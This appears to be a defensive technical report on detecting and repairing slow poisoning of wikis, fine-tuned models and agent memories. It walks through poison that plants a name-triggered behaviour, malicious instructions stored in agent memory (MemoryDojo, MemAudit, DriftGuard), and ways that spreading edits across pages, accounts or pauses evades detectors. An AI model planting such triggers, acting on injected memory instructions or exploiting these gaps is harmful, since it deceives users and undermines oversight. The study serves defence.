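*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed that testing a suspicious batch by training a copy of the model on it alone can wrongly suggest that the batch is safe. In the experiment, a teacher model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A student model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 clean lists, written without the instruction for users with other names, the student answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained the name Michael, and never when it didn't. Training longer on the 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect.

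The old bird names gave a similar result without a teacher model. After fine-tuning on 600 of these names, each given in reply to a request from Michael, one model answered 8.1% of prompts containing the name Michael in a 19th-century manner. Adding 20,000 modern bird names, given in reply to other users, raised this to 71.9%.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model learns the association by contrast. Every poisoned example combines the task with the name Michael, so training on these examples alone can't separate the two and tends to link the trait to the task. Clean examples contain the same task without the trait, so adding them leads the model to link the trait to the name instead. The effect therefore requires a feature that distinguishes all the poisoned examples from the clean ones, as well as a minimum number of poisoned examples.

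Both of these conditions narrow the finding, and the language models in the study were small. Even so, a developer should test a new batch together with the data it will join. The fixed questions should also cover the same variation as the training data, including different user names, departments and formats. In the German experiment, a question set that never mentioned Michael would have shown a change of exactly zero.

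### Scoring the training examples

The developer can also work from the data side and estimate how much each example changes the model. The usual tool is an influence function,

$$I(z)=-\nabla L(v)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z),$$

where $z$ is a training example and $v$ a trusted test example. $L$ is the model's error, and $\nabla L$ is the list of numbers showing how the error responds to small changes in each parameter. $H$ describes how those responses themselves change. The result estimates how much the error on $v$ would change if $z$ counted for more in training, so the developer does not have to retrain the model once for every example.

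Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, used influence estimates to look for poisoned training data in models that summarise documents. They first trained a model on the suspect data and estimated each example's influence on 1,000 clean documents. They then checked the content of the most influential 20% of examples, for instance by asking whether a summary agreed with its source. With 10% of the data poisoned, the method detected false facts with 92% precision and 90% recall for one model.

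The method cannot have found 90% of these poisoned examples, as reported, because it searches only the most influential fifth of the data, which contained just 81% of them. The 90% probably refers to the poisoned examples within that fifth, which would make the overall recall about 73%. Reported recall fell from 90% to 74% on average when the attacker spread the poison evenly over examples of high, medium and low influence. Even if both published figures were right, the same error rates would give a precision of only 29% in a stream with 0.4% poison, the share of hostile edits on the company's wiki.

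The content check would miss the manipulation of the Dorvexin page in any case, because a training example that recommends the drug "with routine monitoring" matches its source, the December page.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, took a different approach. A model's internal state while it processes text is a long list of numbers, and some behaviours correspond to a direction in the space of such lists. The team took 100 harmful requests, each with one reply that complied and one that refused, and subtracted the average state for the refusals from the average state for the compliant replies. This gave a compliance direction $v$. A training example with the reply $y'$ gets the score

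$$s=\bigl(h(y')-h(y)\bigr)\cdot v,$$

where $y$ is the model's own reply to the same prompt and $h$ is the average internal state over a reply. A high score means that the example pushes the model towards compliance. In practice the team replaced $h(y)$ with the state at the end of the prompt, which takes less computing.

The datasets contained ordinary examples, some of which happen to weaken a model's refusals, and no planted poison. The scores separated these harmful examples from the rest well. One version of Llama 3 complied with 12.75% of harmful requests before training, 63.75% after training on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples from a popular dataset, and 1.5% after training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones. The method was only partly successful as a filter. In a related model, removing the highest-scoring fifth of 10,000 examples cut compliance from 61.75% to 32.5%, still about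 three times the original 11%.

Both methods were applied to fixed datasets. Thota and Nilizadeh mention an attack spread across batches, but their main results don't include one, and neither paper reports a test in which poison arrives slowly over many updates. Slow arrival would probably make influence estimates less reliable, because each update would contain too few poisoned examples to stand out. Projection might suit a stream better, since a developer could average the scores of each month's data and feed the averages into a CUSUM. It would need a direction for the manipulation in question, such as "permissive advice on drugs", and someone would have to show that one exists.

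### A schedule for updates

Suppose each monthly update of a fine-tuned model raises the share of permissive answers about Dorvexin by half a percentage point, starting from 5%. The formula from the sample-size example gives the number of answers needed to detect the increase.

| Distance between the two checkpoints | Change in frequency | Answers needed from each |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 5% to 5.5% | 31,200 |
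| Six months | 5% to 8% | 1,055 |
| Twelve months | 5% to 11% | 317 |

A developer who compares each new model only with the previous one would need an enormous sample to detect slow manipulation, while a comparison with last year's model takes an afternoon. The developer therefore has to keep checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from at least the last update, six months ago and a year ago. Another should date from before the stream began or from the last thorough check of the model. Comparing with the last update is still worthwhile because it catches sudden changes early.

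Updates should be small, and the developer should store the data for each one with its checkpoint. Small updates limit how much can go wrong between two checks and narrow the search when something does. But a tiny share of poison in every update can still add up to the few hundred examples that were enough to do harm in several experiments.

Before each release, the developer runs the fixed questions on the new model and the older checkpoints, using the large samples for the dangerous claims. The thresholds have to allow for the extra false alarms that each added checkpoint brings. The results have to be ready before the next training run begins. OpenAI found the source of the goblins only after GPT-5.5 had started training. GPT-5.5 had the habit too, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its programming tool to suppress it.

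## Investigating an alarm and repairing the corpus

In December, the company's monthly test shows that its chatbot now tells kidney patients they can take Dorvexin. A pharmacist finds that the official prescribing information still forbids it, so the advice is wrong regardless of who wrote it. The investigator copies the evidence, finds the date of the first hostile change, lists everything connected with that change and tests which changes affect the answer. The company then decides what the page should say, repairs it and checks the result.

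### From the alarm to a list of suspect changes

The investigator should copy the evidence first, because a repair alters the page and logs expire. If the wiki keeps login data for only three months, each day of delay loses another day's records. The investigator needs every version of the page, the current search index, the versions of the model and search software, and the chatbot's logs. Someone outside the team that edits the page should keep the copies. Once the copies are made, the company can restore the old warning and hide other material with a suspicious lineage while the investigation continues.

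CUSUM gives a first estimate of when the manipulation began, which is just after the running total was last zero. In the ten-day example, the total was last zero on day 4, and the manipulation began on day 5. The estimate can be too late because the first hostile edits may be too mild to raise the total. The investigator should therefore read back to the last version that a qualified person checked in full.

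The chatbot's answers may have gone wrong some time after the hostile edits began. Suppose honest staff made twenty edits to the page besides the forty hostile ones, so the archive holds 61 versions. The investigator can ask the chatbot the kidney question using the middle version, then keep repeating the test with the middle of whichever half contains the change. Six rounds are enough if the answers changed only once. The investigator might find that the chatbot began to allow the drug in September, although the edits began in January. The company would then have to repair the page back to January and use the September date to identify staff who may have received dangerous advice.

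Next, the investigator lists all changes that share an account, a source or a claim with the suspect edits. The accounts lead to their edits on other pages, the small trial to other pages that cite it, and the kidney claim to the FAQ and the training slides. A coordination graph can add accounts that nobody had suspected. The list grows quickly and will include edits by honest people, such as a colleague who cited the same trial in good faith. The investigator should record why each item is on the list, so that a mistaken link can be removed along with everything added because of it.

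### Taking a record out and asking again

Most items on the list will have had no effect on the chatbot. To find those that did, the investigator can use the removal test from *MemPoison*, taking out one record and asking the question again. For an edited page, the investigator restores the earlier wording, because deleting the whole passage would also remove correct information. The investigator again needs to collect many answers for each version, keeping the model and search settings unchanged.

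*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, May 2026) automated this test for the memories of AI agents. The method starts from answers or actions that someone has already recognised as harmful. For each one, it removes each retrieved record in turn and repeats the task. A record scores 1 if the harm disappears without it and 0 if the harm remains, and the method adds up each record's scores over all the harmful outputs.

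A second score comes from a consistency graph, which joins each record to others on similar subjects. A small language model judges whether two joined records contradict each other, and the score is

$$A(m)=\sum_{m'}w(m,m')\,\mathrm{sim}(m,m').$$

Here $w$ measures the contradiction between $m$ and a neighbour $m'$, and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how similar their subjects are, so a record that contradicts many close neighbours scores high. The method puts both scores on the same scale, ranks the records by 60% of the first plus 40% of the second, and removes those at the top.

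The team tested it on two tasks in which an attacker had planted false records through ordinary conversations with the agent. In one, the agent answered multiple-choice questions, and 20% of its records were false. In the other, it shopped in a simulated online store, and 15% were false. The table shows how often the attack succeeded across three language models.

| Records removed | Questions | Shopping |
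|---|---|---|
| None | 50–70% | 80–83% |
| The same number at random | 49–74% | 78–87% |
| Chosen by the removal test alone | 28–34% | 46–48% |
| Chosen by the graph alone | 32–49% | 45–50% |
| Chosen by both | 0–10% | 0% |

The two signals clearly complement each other, but the bottom row probably overstates how well they work together. Tan and colleagues tried four weights on these same tasks, and 60% worked best. With a weight of 40% or 80%, the attack still succeeded in 19% to 40% of cases. The scores also cover only the attacked tasks, so they don't show how many honest records the method removed.

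The method needs no training and only modest computing power, and the graph runs on one ordinary graphics card. Most of the computing goes into repeating tasks. Twenty harmful answers with five retrieved records each would take a hundred repeats. The method also depends on the earlier steps, because investigators can't repeat a task without knowing what the agent had retrieved, and they can test only the harmful answers that someone noticed.

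### Predicting the result of the test

An agent that acts on its memory may do harm before anyone investigates, and repeating every task several times while a user waits would take too long. *DriftGuard* (November 2026) runs the repetitions in advance and trains a model to predict their outcome.

To make the training data, the researchers stopped an agent before each action and let it finish the task twice, once with its memory records intact and once with one of them neutralised. To neutralise a record, a language model rewrites it to remove a suspected harmful instruction while keeping the useful facts. The researchers noted whether the rewrite changed the agent's next action, stopped an attack, prevented a rule violation or turned a failure into a success. They ran each comparison three times and took the majority result. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict these four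 outcomes from information available before the action. In use, this model scores every retrieved record, and a language model rewrites those above a threshold before the agent reads them.

The predictions are useful but far from reliable. On the hardest of three test sets, with one recent model as the agent, 4.1% of the retrieved records caused harm of this kind. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the other records, the predictor found 55% of the harmful ones, compared with 40% for the best general-purpose model the researchers tried. At those rates, about one in five flagged records would be harmful.

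*DriftGuard* did much better as a live defence, since rewriting an honest record usually does little damage. Across three kinds of attack and three sets of tasks, the attacks succeeded in 20% to 77% of cases without a defence and in 3% to 6% with *DriftGuard*. The agents also completed more of their tasks. The thresholds were very low, between 0.03 and 0.09, and the researchers had to set them separately for each set of tasks. When they lowered the threshold almost to zero, the system rewrote nearly everything and the agents' task success rate collapsed.

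The system added 1.5 seconds per task, compared with 6 to 17 seconds for three other defences, and testing each record directly took about 20 times as long. These figures exclude the work of producing the training data, which required about fifteen completed runs for every action with four retrieved records. Investigators can use the scores to decide quickly which records to test properly. The original wording has to stay on file, because a neutralised record no longer contains the evidence.

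### When several records support the same answer

Both methods remove or rewrite one record at a time, so they can miss records that act together. By December, the FAQ and the training slides have copied the new advice from the Dorvexin page. The invented figures below show what happens when the investigator restores the January wording in each of them.

| January wording restored in | Answers that allow the drug, out of 100 |
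|---|---|
| None | 95 |
| The drug-safety page only | 90 |
| The FAQ only | 94 |
| The training slides only | 95 |
| All three | 5 |

With 100 answers per row, even the difference between 95 and 90 could be chance, so all three texts would pass a test of single records. Yet together they account for nearly all of the wrong answers. Removing texts in pairs would also fail, because one false text would always remain. Testing every combination soon becomes impossible, since ten passages have 1,023 combinations and forty edits have more than a trillion. The investigator should instead remove suspect changes in whole groups, such as everything from one account or every statement of the kidney claim.

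Tan and colleagues found the same weakness when they raised the share of false records. With 25% false records, the attack on the question-answering agent still succeeded in 40% to 70% of cases after the audit, and with 50% it succeeded in at least 90%. The false records had begun to support each other, so removing one changed little. The graph also fails, because when two records conflict, each contradicts the other. If most records say that kidney patients can take Dorvexin, the one correct entry that forbids it looks like the anomaly. Tan and colleagues suggest rollback or a general clean-up for a memory in this state.

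### Choosing a repair

Full rollback restores an earlier version of the corpus and discards everything since. It is quick and removes even the hostile changes the investigator missed, provided the attack's start date is right. But rolling back the company's whole wiki to January would remove 9,960 honest edits along with forty hostile ones. Rolling back only the Dorvexin page would still remove the twenty honest edits there, some of which build on hostile ones.

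| Edit | Editor | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hostile | Moves the kidney-injury figures to an appendix |
| 2 | Honest | Corrects a wrong figure in the appendix |
| 3 | Hostile | Replaces "must not take" with "can take with close monitoring" |
| 4 | Honest | Adds "Check kidney function every month" after that sentence |
| 5 | Honest | Adds a warning about a newly discovered interaction with an antibiotic |

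Rolling back to the version before edit 1 restores the kidney warning, but it also restores the wrong figure and deletes the antibiotic warning, so the repair creates a new danger for patients.

Selective reversal undoes only edits 1 and 3. The antibiotic warning survives because it doesn't depend on either. The other two honest edits cause problems. Restoring the old figures in the main text brings back the error unless someone applies the correction there. "Check kidney function every month" now follows a sentence that forbids the drug, so a reader could take it to mean that some kidney patients may have it. Software can detect that two edits change the same words, but edit 4 depends on the meaning of edit 3.

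The third option is correction, in which a pharmacist rewrites the passage from the current evidence, keeps edits 2 and 5, and drops edit 4. This takes the longest but gives the best text. It seems right for a page on drug safety, while rollback suits an abandoned page or an agent's memory with little worth saving. A company can also combine the two approaches by restoring the old page at once, then adding the honest edits back as someone checks them.

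If the company has fine-tuned a model on the wiki, the developer has to repair the model separately. The developer goes back to a checkpoint from before the start date, removes the suspect examples and repeats the later updates with the remaining data. Choosing a start date that is too early adds some extra training, but choosing one that is too late leaves part of the poison in the model. If the company updates its model monthly and dates the first edit to June when it was actually made in January, the restored checkpoint will already have been trained on several months of hostile text. Training the current model further on corrected statements takes less computation, but the old advice may then remain in answers to questions that nobody tested.

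After the repair, the company rebuilds the search index and any software-generated summaries of the old text, then repeats the test that raised the alarm. The share of answers that allow the drug should return to about 5%, its January level. The pharmacist's version becomes the new baseline, and the page's running total resets to zero. For some months, the company should also watch for the same claim on other pages and from other accounts, since the manipulator may try again elsewhere.

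### The dispute over Israel and Palestine on Wikipedia

Punishing the people behind the changes is a different task from repairing the text, and repair becomes difficult when people disagree about what the text should say. A long dispute on English Wikipedia illustrates both points. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American Jewish civil-rights group, has a unit that mainly challenges Wikipedia's entries on Israel and Palestine, according to The American Prospect (2026).

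In March 2025, ADL's *Editing for Hate* accused 30 Wikipedia editors of coordinating for years to play up criticism of Israel and play down Palestinian violence and antisemitism. ADL identified them by how soon after one another they edited pages on these subjects. It then compared them with three groups of 30: the most active editors of the page on the Gaza war, the most active editors of the page on China-United States relations, and random editors from Wikipedia's 5,000 most active.

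| Measure | Accused editors | Gaza war | China–US | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages mentioning others in the group, past year | 1,012 | 234 | 36 | 6 |
| Edits within an hour of each other on the same page, ten years | 71,855 | 45,925 | 4,961 | 486 |

The accused editors also voted the same way 90% of the time when deciding which articles to keep, compared with 68% for the Gaza war group.

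The timing figures are weak evidence. ADL chose the 30 editors because they edited close together in time, so the selection partly explains their high count of close edits. The 30 were also more than twice as active as the other groups, which could by itself explain why their count was 1.6 times that of the Gaza war editors. The messages and votes are stronger evidence, though people who share an interest and a point of view would also talk more and vote alike. ADL also cites earlier investigations that found editors organising on the chat service Discord, and says that one lead editor was banned indefinitely from the site. This is more direct evidence of coordination, but it doesn't show that all 30 took part.

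Wikipedia had already acted two months earlier. In January 2025 its Arbitration Committee, a group of elected volunteers who rule on editors' conduct, barred eight editors from the topic, Duffy reported for CNN in *The ADL says Wikipedia contains antisemitic bias*. The editors came "from both sides", according to a headline in The Forward's *Wikipedia* coverage. The committee also restricted editing of articles on the conflict to experienced editors.

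The Wikimedia Foundation condemned antisemitism but told Duffy that the report contained "unsupported and problematic claims", that ADL had not asked it for context, and that many of the recommended measures already existed. In 2024 Wikipedia's editors rated ADL "generally unreliable" on the conflict, because it is both an advocacy and a research organisation, but reliable on other subjects. The Foundation declined to overrule them when more than 40 Jewish groups asked it to, according to The Forward's *Wikipedia’s operator rejects Jewish groups’ call to override editors on ADL trustworthiness*. The administrator JPxG (2024), responding to a different report on anti-Israel bias, pointed out that anyone can already read a log of every formal action an administrator takes.

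Independent researchers also disagreed, including the historian Shira Klein, whose work ADL had cited. In The Forward's *Is Wikipedia a cesspool of antisemitism?*, she objected that the report treats criticism of Israel as antisemitism. She argued that proof of foul play would require articles that repeatedly contradict the scholarly literature, and that ADL had shown none. The page history also differs from ADL's account of one example. An editor cited grammar when deleting a line about groups that seek Israel's destruction, and others restored a reworded version within two days.

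Klein's former co-author, Jan Grabowski, defended the report in a letter that The Forward headlined *ADL report on antisemitism on Wikipedia is accurate*. *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust* (Grabowski and Klein, 2023) described how a group of editors had spent a decade promoting a Polish nationalist version of that history. Although the two experts agreed about that slow manipulation of Wikipedia, they disagreed about the ADL report's evidence for another. Loren Terveen, a computer scientist who studies Wikipedia, told Duffy that editors have to interpret what a "neutral point of view" means and will argue about it.

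### What remained after the bans

In October 2026, ADL's *Damage Done* (2026) returned to the subject. It counted six editors with topic bans and three banned from the whole site, and concluded that nobody had systematically checked what they had written. Israel National News' *ADL* (2026) reported that 91% of one site-banned editor's work on six prominent articles was still in place. This editor had removed evidence of atrocities on 7 October 2023, including sexual violence, from the Gaza war article, and that evidence had not been restored.

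ADL also reported that coordinated activity had fallen by about 95%, but that 19 accounts, eight from the original group and 11 new, were still shaping the topic. At least two of the 19 had edited each of 229 articles, and the new accounts had made the latest edit on about 60% of these. According to Israel National News, ADL also found that the editing had become subtler, with articles "rebuilding" slowly enough that no single edit drew attention.

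These counts are weaker evidence than they seem. Both good and bad text survive, so the 91% would need to be compared with the figure for other editors' work on the same six articles. The articles are also among Wikipedia's most read, so others have had many chances to object, although opponents may have given up after years of argument. The latest edit to a page may change only a comma, so it is weak evidence of who wrote the rest. Slow rebuilding by several people is also how most Wikipedia articles develop.

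Even if ADL is wrong about these editors, its central point holds for any corpus. Banning an account stops its future edits but doesn't remove its past ones. If the company dismissed everyone behind the forty Dorvexin edits and did nothing else, its chatbot would keep recommending the drug to kidney patients. A ban also doesn't show that the text is wrong, since the Arbitration Committee judges conduct, and a rude editor can be right about the facts. Reverting everything a banned editor wrote could therefore do as much damage as leaving it all in place.

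The text needs its own review, covering deletions as well as additions. Hiding the editors' names would help reviewers judge each change on its merits. It would also protect the editors, who mostly work under pseudonyms and have reason to fear exposure. Columbia Journalism Review describes a plan by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, to identify them with facial recognition and hacked passwords. Reviewers can compare each statement about Dorvexin with the prescribing information. They may never agree on neutral wording about Israel and Palestine, but they can still check whether each cited source supports its sentence and whether a deleted source was sound.

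## Measuring whether the monitoring works

The company's alarm went off in December, about eleven months after the first hostile edit. To find out whether its monitoring would do better next time, the company needs to measure five things.

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Detection delay | Time from the first hostile change to the alarm |
| Displacement before detection | How far the text has moved by then, for example on the five-level scale of advice |
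| False alarms a year | Alarms about changes that turn out to be honest |
| Reviewer hours | Time spent on all alarms, true and false |
| Smallest rate reliably found | The slowest campaign that the system catches in, say, nine tests out of ten |

Developers usually report accuracy on a fixed test set instead. Such a set contains separate edits, with no campaign start date from which to measure detection delay. Its mix of good and bad edits also rarely matches the real one, so it gives poor estimates of false alarms and workload.

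Accuracy also doesn't show how a filter's mistakes are distributed. Suppose a filter catches 10% of hostile edits. If it has an independent 10% chance of catching each of the forty Dorvexin edits, the probability that it catches at least one is $1-0.9^{40}\approx0.985$. If it instead catches every edit by one manipulator in ten and none by the others, its accuracy is the same, but it misses nine campaigns out of ten.

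### Replaying a year with a known campaign

The company can measure all five on a private copy of the wiki. Software replays last year's real edits in order and adds hostile edits that testers wrote in advance. At each point, the monitoring may use only the data it would have had on that date. The testers know when the campaign began and what it changed, so they can calculate the delay and the displacement. They count false alarms by running a replay without a campaign. They then repeat the replay with hostile edits added at several rates and plot the share of campaigns detected against the rate.

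The next table shows such a curve for a simple detector that raises an alarm when a page receives ten softening edits within twelve months. The calculation assumes that half of the hostile edits soften the text and that the software labels every edit correctly. It ignores honest edits.

| Hostile edits in a year | All on one page | Split over two pages | Split over four pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
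| 20 | 59% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 30 | 98% | 28% | 0% |
| 40 | almost 100% | 83% | 0.4% |

For campaigns on a single page, the detection rate reaches 90% at 26 edits a year. The detector nearly always misses forty edits spread over four pages, although it would almost always catch them on one page. Testing only single-page campaigns would therefore overstate how well it works. Pauses also lower the detection rate, which is 83% when the manipulator makes twenty edits in one spring, stops for over a year and then makes twenty more.

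A CUSUM that updates with every edit is less affected by a pause, because its total doesn't change when there are no edits. Honest edits do lower the total, but slowly. In the earlier example of a page total, ten hostile edits raise it by about 6.1 on average, and about 65 honest edits bring it back to zero. On a busy page, a manipulator who alternates bursts and pauses could therefore often stay below the threshold of 11.5. The tests should also vary the number of accounts and cited sources, because a system that groups edits by account may reliably detect one busy account but miss forty accounts with one edit each.

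Someone other than the detector's developer should write the campaigns, and the company should hold back a few patterns for a final test. Otherwise the developer will tune the detector to the test campaigns.

A few replays give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If the system finds all of 20 replayed campaigns, its true detection rate could still be as low as 86%, since $0.86^{20}\approx0.05$. To show with 95% confidence that it finds at least 95% of such campaigns, it would have to find 59 out of 59. False alarm rates are even harder to measure. A detector that averages three false alarms a year has a 5% chance of a year without any, because $e^{-3}\approx0.05$. Confirming with 95% confidence that false alarms average no more than one every ten years would therefore take about thirty years without one. For detectors that monitor pages separately, a one-year replay of 5,000 pages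 provides 5,000 page-years of data, though these count as fewer independent page-years if the pages share noise.

The replayed year may also contain a real campaign that nobody has found, so someone should read the apparent false alarms before counting them as false. A more basic limitation is that a replay leaves out people's reactions, such as the objection a colleague might have raised to the softened warning in March.

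### False statements planted in live Wikipedia

Some experimenters have measured those reactions directly. In *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia*, Magnus (2008) tested how quickly editors correct small errors. In November and December 2007, Magnus added one- or two-sentence false claims to articles on philosophers, such as that David Hume wrestled with local sportsmen in Bristol. Magnus removed any that were still there after 48 hours.

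Magnus's log, *Fibs in Wikipedia*, lists 36 false statements, or "fibs", that Magnus inserted. Within 48 hours, editors removed 15 and flagged 3 as doubtful, which left 18. Some of the removals were connected. For example, one volunteer undid three fibs in a row, in the order in which Magnus had entered them. *On Trusting Wikipedia* (Magnus 2009) calls this an association effect, in which an editor who finds one false statement checks what else the same person has changed. After adjusting for this and other factors, Magnus counted 10 of 28 fibs as caught, or 36%. In an earlier test, Alex Halavais had inserted 13 false claims from one account, and editors deleted all of them within three hours. Because of the association effect, that result is closer to one test than to 13 separate tests.

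Magnus repeated the experiment in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (2023). According to the extract in Bayer (2023), *Readers prefer ChatGPT over Wikipedia*, Magnus planted 33 of the same fibs between July and November 2022, one at a time and from various network addresses. Editors corrected 12 within 48 hours, and Magnus removed the other 21. The correction rate was again 36%, but with so few fibs, either result is compatible with a true rate from about a fifth to a half. Wikipedia's defences could therefore have improved or worsened considerably without this experiment showing it.

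The 48-hour catch rate also shouldn't be extrapolated to a year, because in the 2007 log the rate dropped sharply after nine hours. Twenty fibs were left by then, and editors caught only two of them in the remaining 39 hours. *48 Hours on Wikipedia* (Anderson, 2008) reports a median response time of 2 hours and 15 minutes. If editors had kept catching 36% of the remaining fibs every two days, only about one in 800 would have survived a month. The fib about Hume was flagged after about 52 hours, just after a vandal's obscene edit had brought someone to the page.

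Longer tests are consistent with this. According to Magnus, a sentence that the writer Dan Tynan invented and added to an executive's biography lasted three months and nearly 200 edits. Gregory Kohs planted misinformation in 30 articles, and in 63% of cases it persisted for weeks or months (quoted by Durusau, 2015, in *Most misinformation inserted into Wikipedia may persist*). Like the hoaxes in the 2016 study, false statements seem either to disappear quickly or to last. A 48-hour test therefore mainly measures how well volunteers catch false statements when they check new edits, and a slow manipulator has to get past the same volunteers. The fibs were also new claims without citations, which are probably easier to notice than a reworded warning.

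### Testing reviewers without their consent

Magnus's experiments exposed readers to false statements for up to two days, but these were only trivia about dead philosophers. The same test on the live Dorvexin page could injure a patient. Testing unsuspecting reviewers can do harm even if the false content never reaches a user, as University of Minnesota researchers found when they tested reviewers of the Linux operating system.

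In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu sent small patches, or proposed code changes, to the developers of the Linux kernel to show that someone could hide a security flaw in a minor fix. According to the programme committee of the conference that had accepted their paper, IEEE S&P (2021), three of the five patches sent from two anonymous email addresses contained bugs. The developers accepted none of those three, but for reasons "not necessarily related to the bugs themselves". The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well the reviewers detect hidden flaws.

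The committee objected that the researchers had deceived the developers, had not debriefed them and had risked putting bugs into critical software. The university's ethics board had decided that the experiment was not research on human subjects, but the committee found that the board had received too little detail about it. Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper.

In April 2021, after another batch of poor patches from the same group, a senior kernel developer banned the whole university from contributing. Developers then re-examined 435 of its earlier contributions. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that 349 were correct and 39 needed fixing. Sharma's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* reports that the work took more than 80 people.

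The researchers argued that a test with advance warning measures nothing. In *An open letter to the Linux community*, Lu (2021) apologised but explained that the group had not asked permission because the maintainers would then have been on the lookout. Giacomo Tesio, a reader of the letter, thanked the researchers and argued that such experiments should continue without anybody's knowledge, since people would otherwise prevent the failures from coming to light. The developer Willy Tarreau replied that many reviewers do this work in the evening in their spare time, that everyone already knew Linux needed more of them, and that setting traps did not help.

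A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) compared the patches to the fake phishing emails that employers send to see which staff click. Another reader replied that a senior person authorises those tests and employees have usually agreed to them as a condition of using the system.

That difference also answers much of Lu's argument. Reviewers in a test must not know which item is false, but they can know that tests take place. The company can ask them to agree that some alarms will come from a private copy, and tell them afterwards which ones did. Knowing about the tests may make them slightly more alert than usual, so the results would be somewhat optimistic. The conference committee likewise thought that a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have had equal or greater scientific value, with much less potential for harm.

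Guidance differs on whose consent is enough. Wu and Lu's withdrawal letter recommends getting community leaders' approval beforehand. The Linux kernel community's *Researcher Guidelines* are stricter, requiring the explicit agreement of each developer involved. They also state that developers have not consented to receiving intentionally flawed patches.

### The random audit as a benchmark

Monitoring is worth its cost only if it finds more than reviewers would find by reading documents at random for the same number of hours. Suppose a share $p$ of the documents is bad, and a reviewer who reads a bad document recognises it with probability $s$. The number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is

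$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-ps)}\approx\frac{3}{ps}.$$

The table gives the results for a large corpus, at five minutes per check.

| Share of bad documents | Reviewers always recognise them | Reviewers recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,000 checks (250 hours) | 6,000 checks (500 hours) |
| 250 in a million | 12,000 checks (1,000 hours) | 24,000 checks (2,000 hours) |

If reviewers miss half of the bad documents, they have to check twice as many, which means reading 6,000 documents once each in the first row. Having two reviewers read every document would take more work. If their mistakes are independent, they would together recognise 75% of the bad documents and need only 4,000 documents, but that means 8,000 readings. If every text in a campaign fools every reviewer, no number of checks is enough to detect it.

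The second row matters for training data because Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to implant a backdoor. In a corpus of 100 million documents, finding one of those 250 would take about 1.2 million checks, even if reviewers made no mistakes. A larger corpus would require more checks, even though the attacker would need the same number of documents.

On the company's wiki, forty of the year's 10,000 edits are hostile. A random sample of about 720 edits would have a 95% chance of including at least one hostile edit, and reading the sample would take only 60 hours. But if reviewers recognise only one hostile edit in ten, they need to read about 7,200 edits, most of the year's total, for the same chance of catching one. Reviewers would recognise an error much more easily if they compared whole pages with the official prescribing information. But if only one of 5,000 pages had been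 altered, they would have to read 4,750 pages for a 95% chance of reaching it.

In the first base-rate example, the weak filter raised 104 alarms, four of them for hostile edits. A random audit of 104 edits would include 0.4 hostile edits on average, so the filter finds almost ten times as many. But if reviewers recognise one hostile edit in ten, they have only a 34% chance of recognising at least one of those four. Showing reviewers a year's changes side by side may therefore improve detection more than a better filter would.

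A small random audit is worth keeping even after a detector outperforms it. A manipulator can learn to avoid a detector's rules but can't predict what a random audit will check, and the audit may find kinds of campaigns nobody thought to test for.

### Benchmarks for agents' memories

Most published tests of poisoning plant all the false texts at once in a store that doesn't otherwise change. *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark, instead tests AI agents over a series of sessions in which they keep writing to their memories. Its 155 series include tasks such as handling email, banking and booking travel. In 93 series, all the tasks are of one type. Another 31 mix four types and run for up to 60 sessions. The last 31 do the same after the agent has stored about 48 ordinary conversations.

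In each run, the researchers add one malicious instruction to something the agent reads, usually in the first session, and then leave the agent to work. They check separately whether the instruction enters the memory, whether the agent retrieves it in later tasks and whether the agent then does what the attacker wanted. The table shows the results for five memory systems on one type of task. All the tests used the model GPT-5.6 Luna and malicious instructions that the researchers had refined for each system.

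| Memory system | Runs in which the instruction was stored | Later tasks in which the agent retrieved it | Later tasks in which the attack succeeded | Runs with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 44% | 71% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 9% | 30% |
| Letta | 96% | 72% | 46% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 21% | 40% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 30% | 67% |

Graphiti stored the instruction in every run, but the agent acted on it in only 9% of later tasks, so a monitor that watched only the agent's actions would often miss a poisoned memory. In 63% of the later A-MEM tasks in which the agent retrieved the instruction, at least one retrieved entry was a copy or rewrite from after the original session. Deleting the first entry would not have removed these later versions.

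In the mixed tasks, attacks on four systems became rarer in later sessions, but Letta's rate stayed at around 15% even after more than 30 sessions. With the stored conversations added, Letta's rate fell to zero, while 13% to 45% of runs in the other four systems still had at least one successful attack. A short test on an empty memory would have ranked the systems differently.

Each *MemoryDojo* run still contains one explicit instruction, rather than the many plausible changes that make up slow manipulation. The paper leaves repeated poisoning and a systematic test of defences to future work, so the benchmark doesn't yet report detection delays or false alarms. A benchmark for documents that drift over weeks would need dated honest revisions, a series of small hostile ones and an attack start date hidden from the detector. A company that has built a replay test already has all three, though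 it may be unwilling to publish its edit history.
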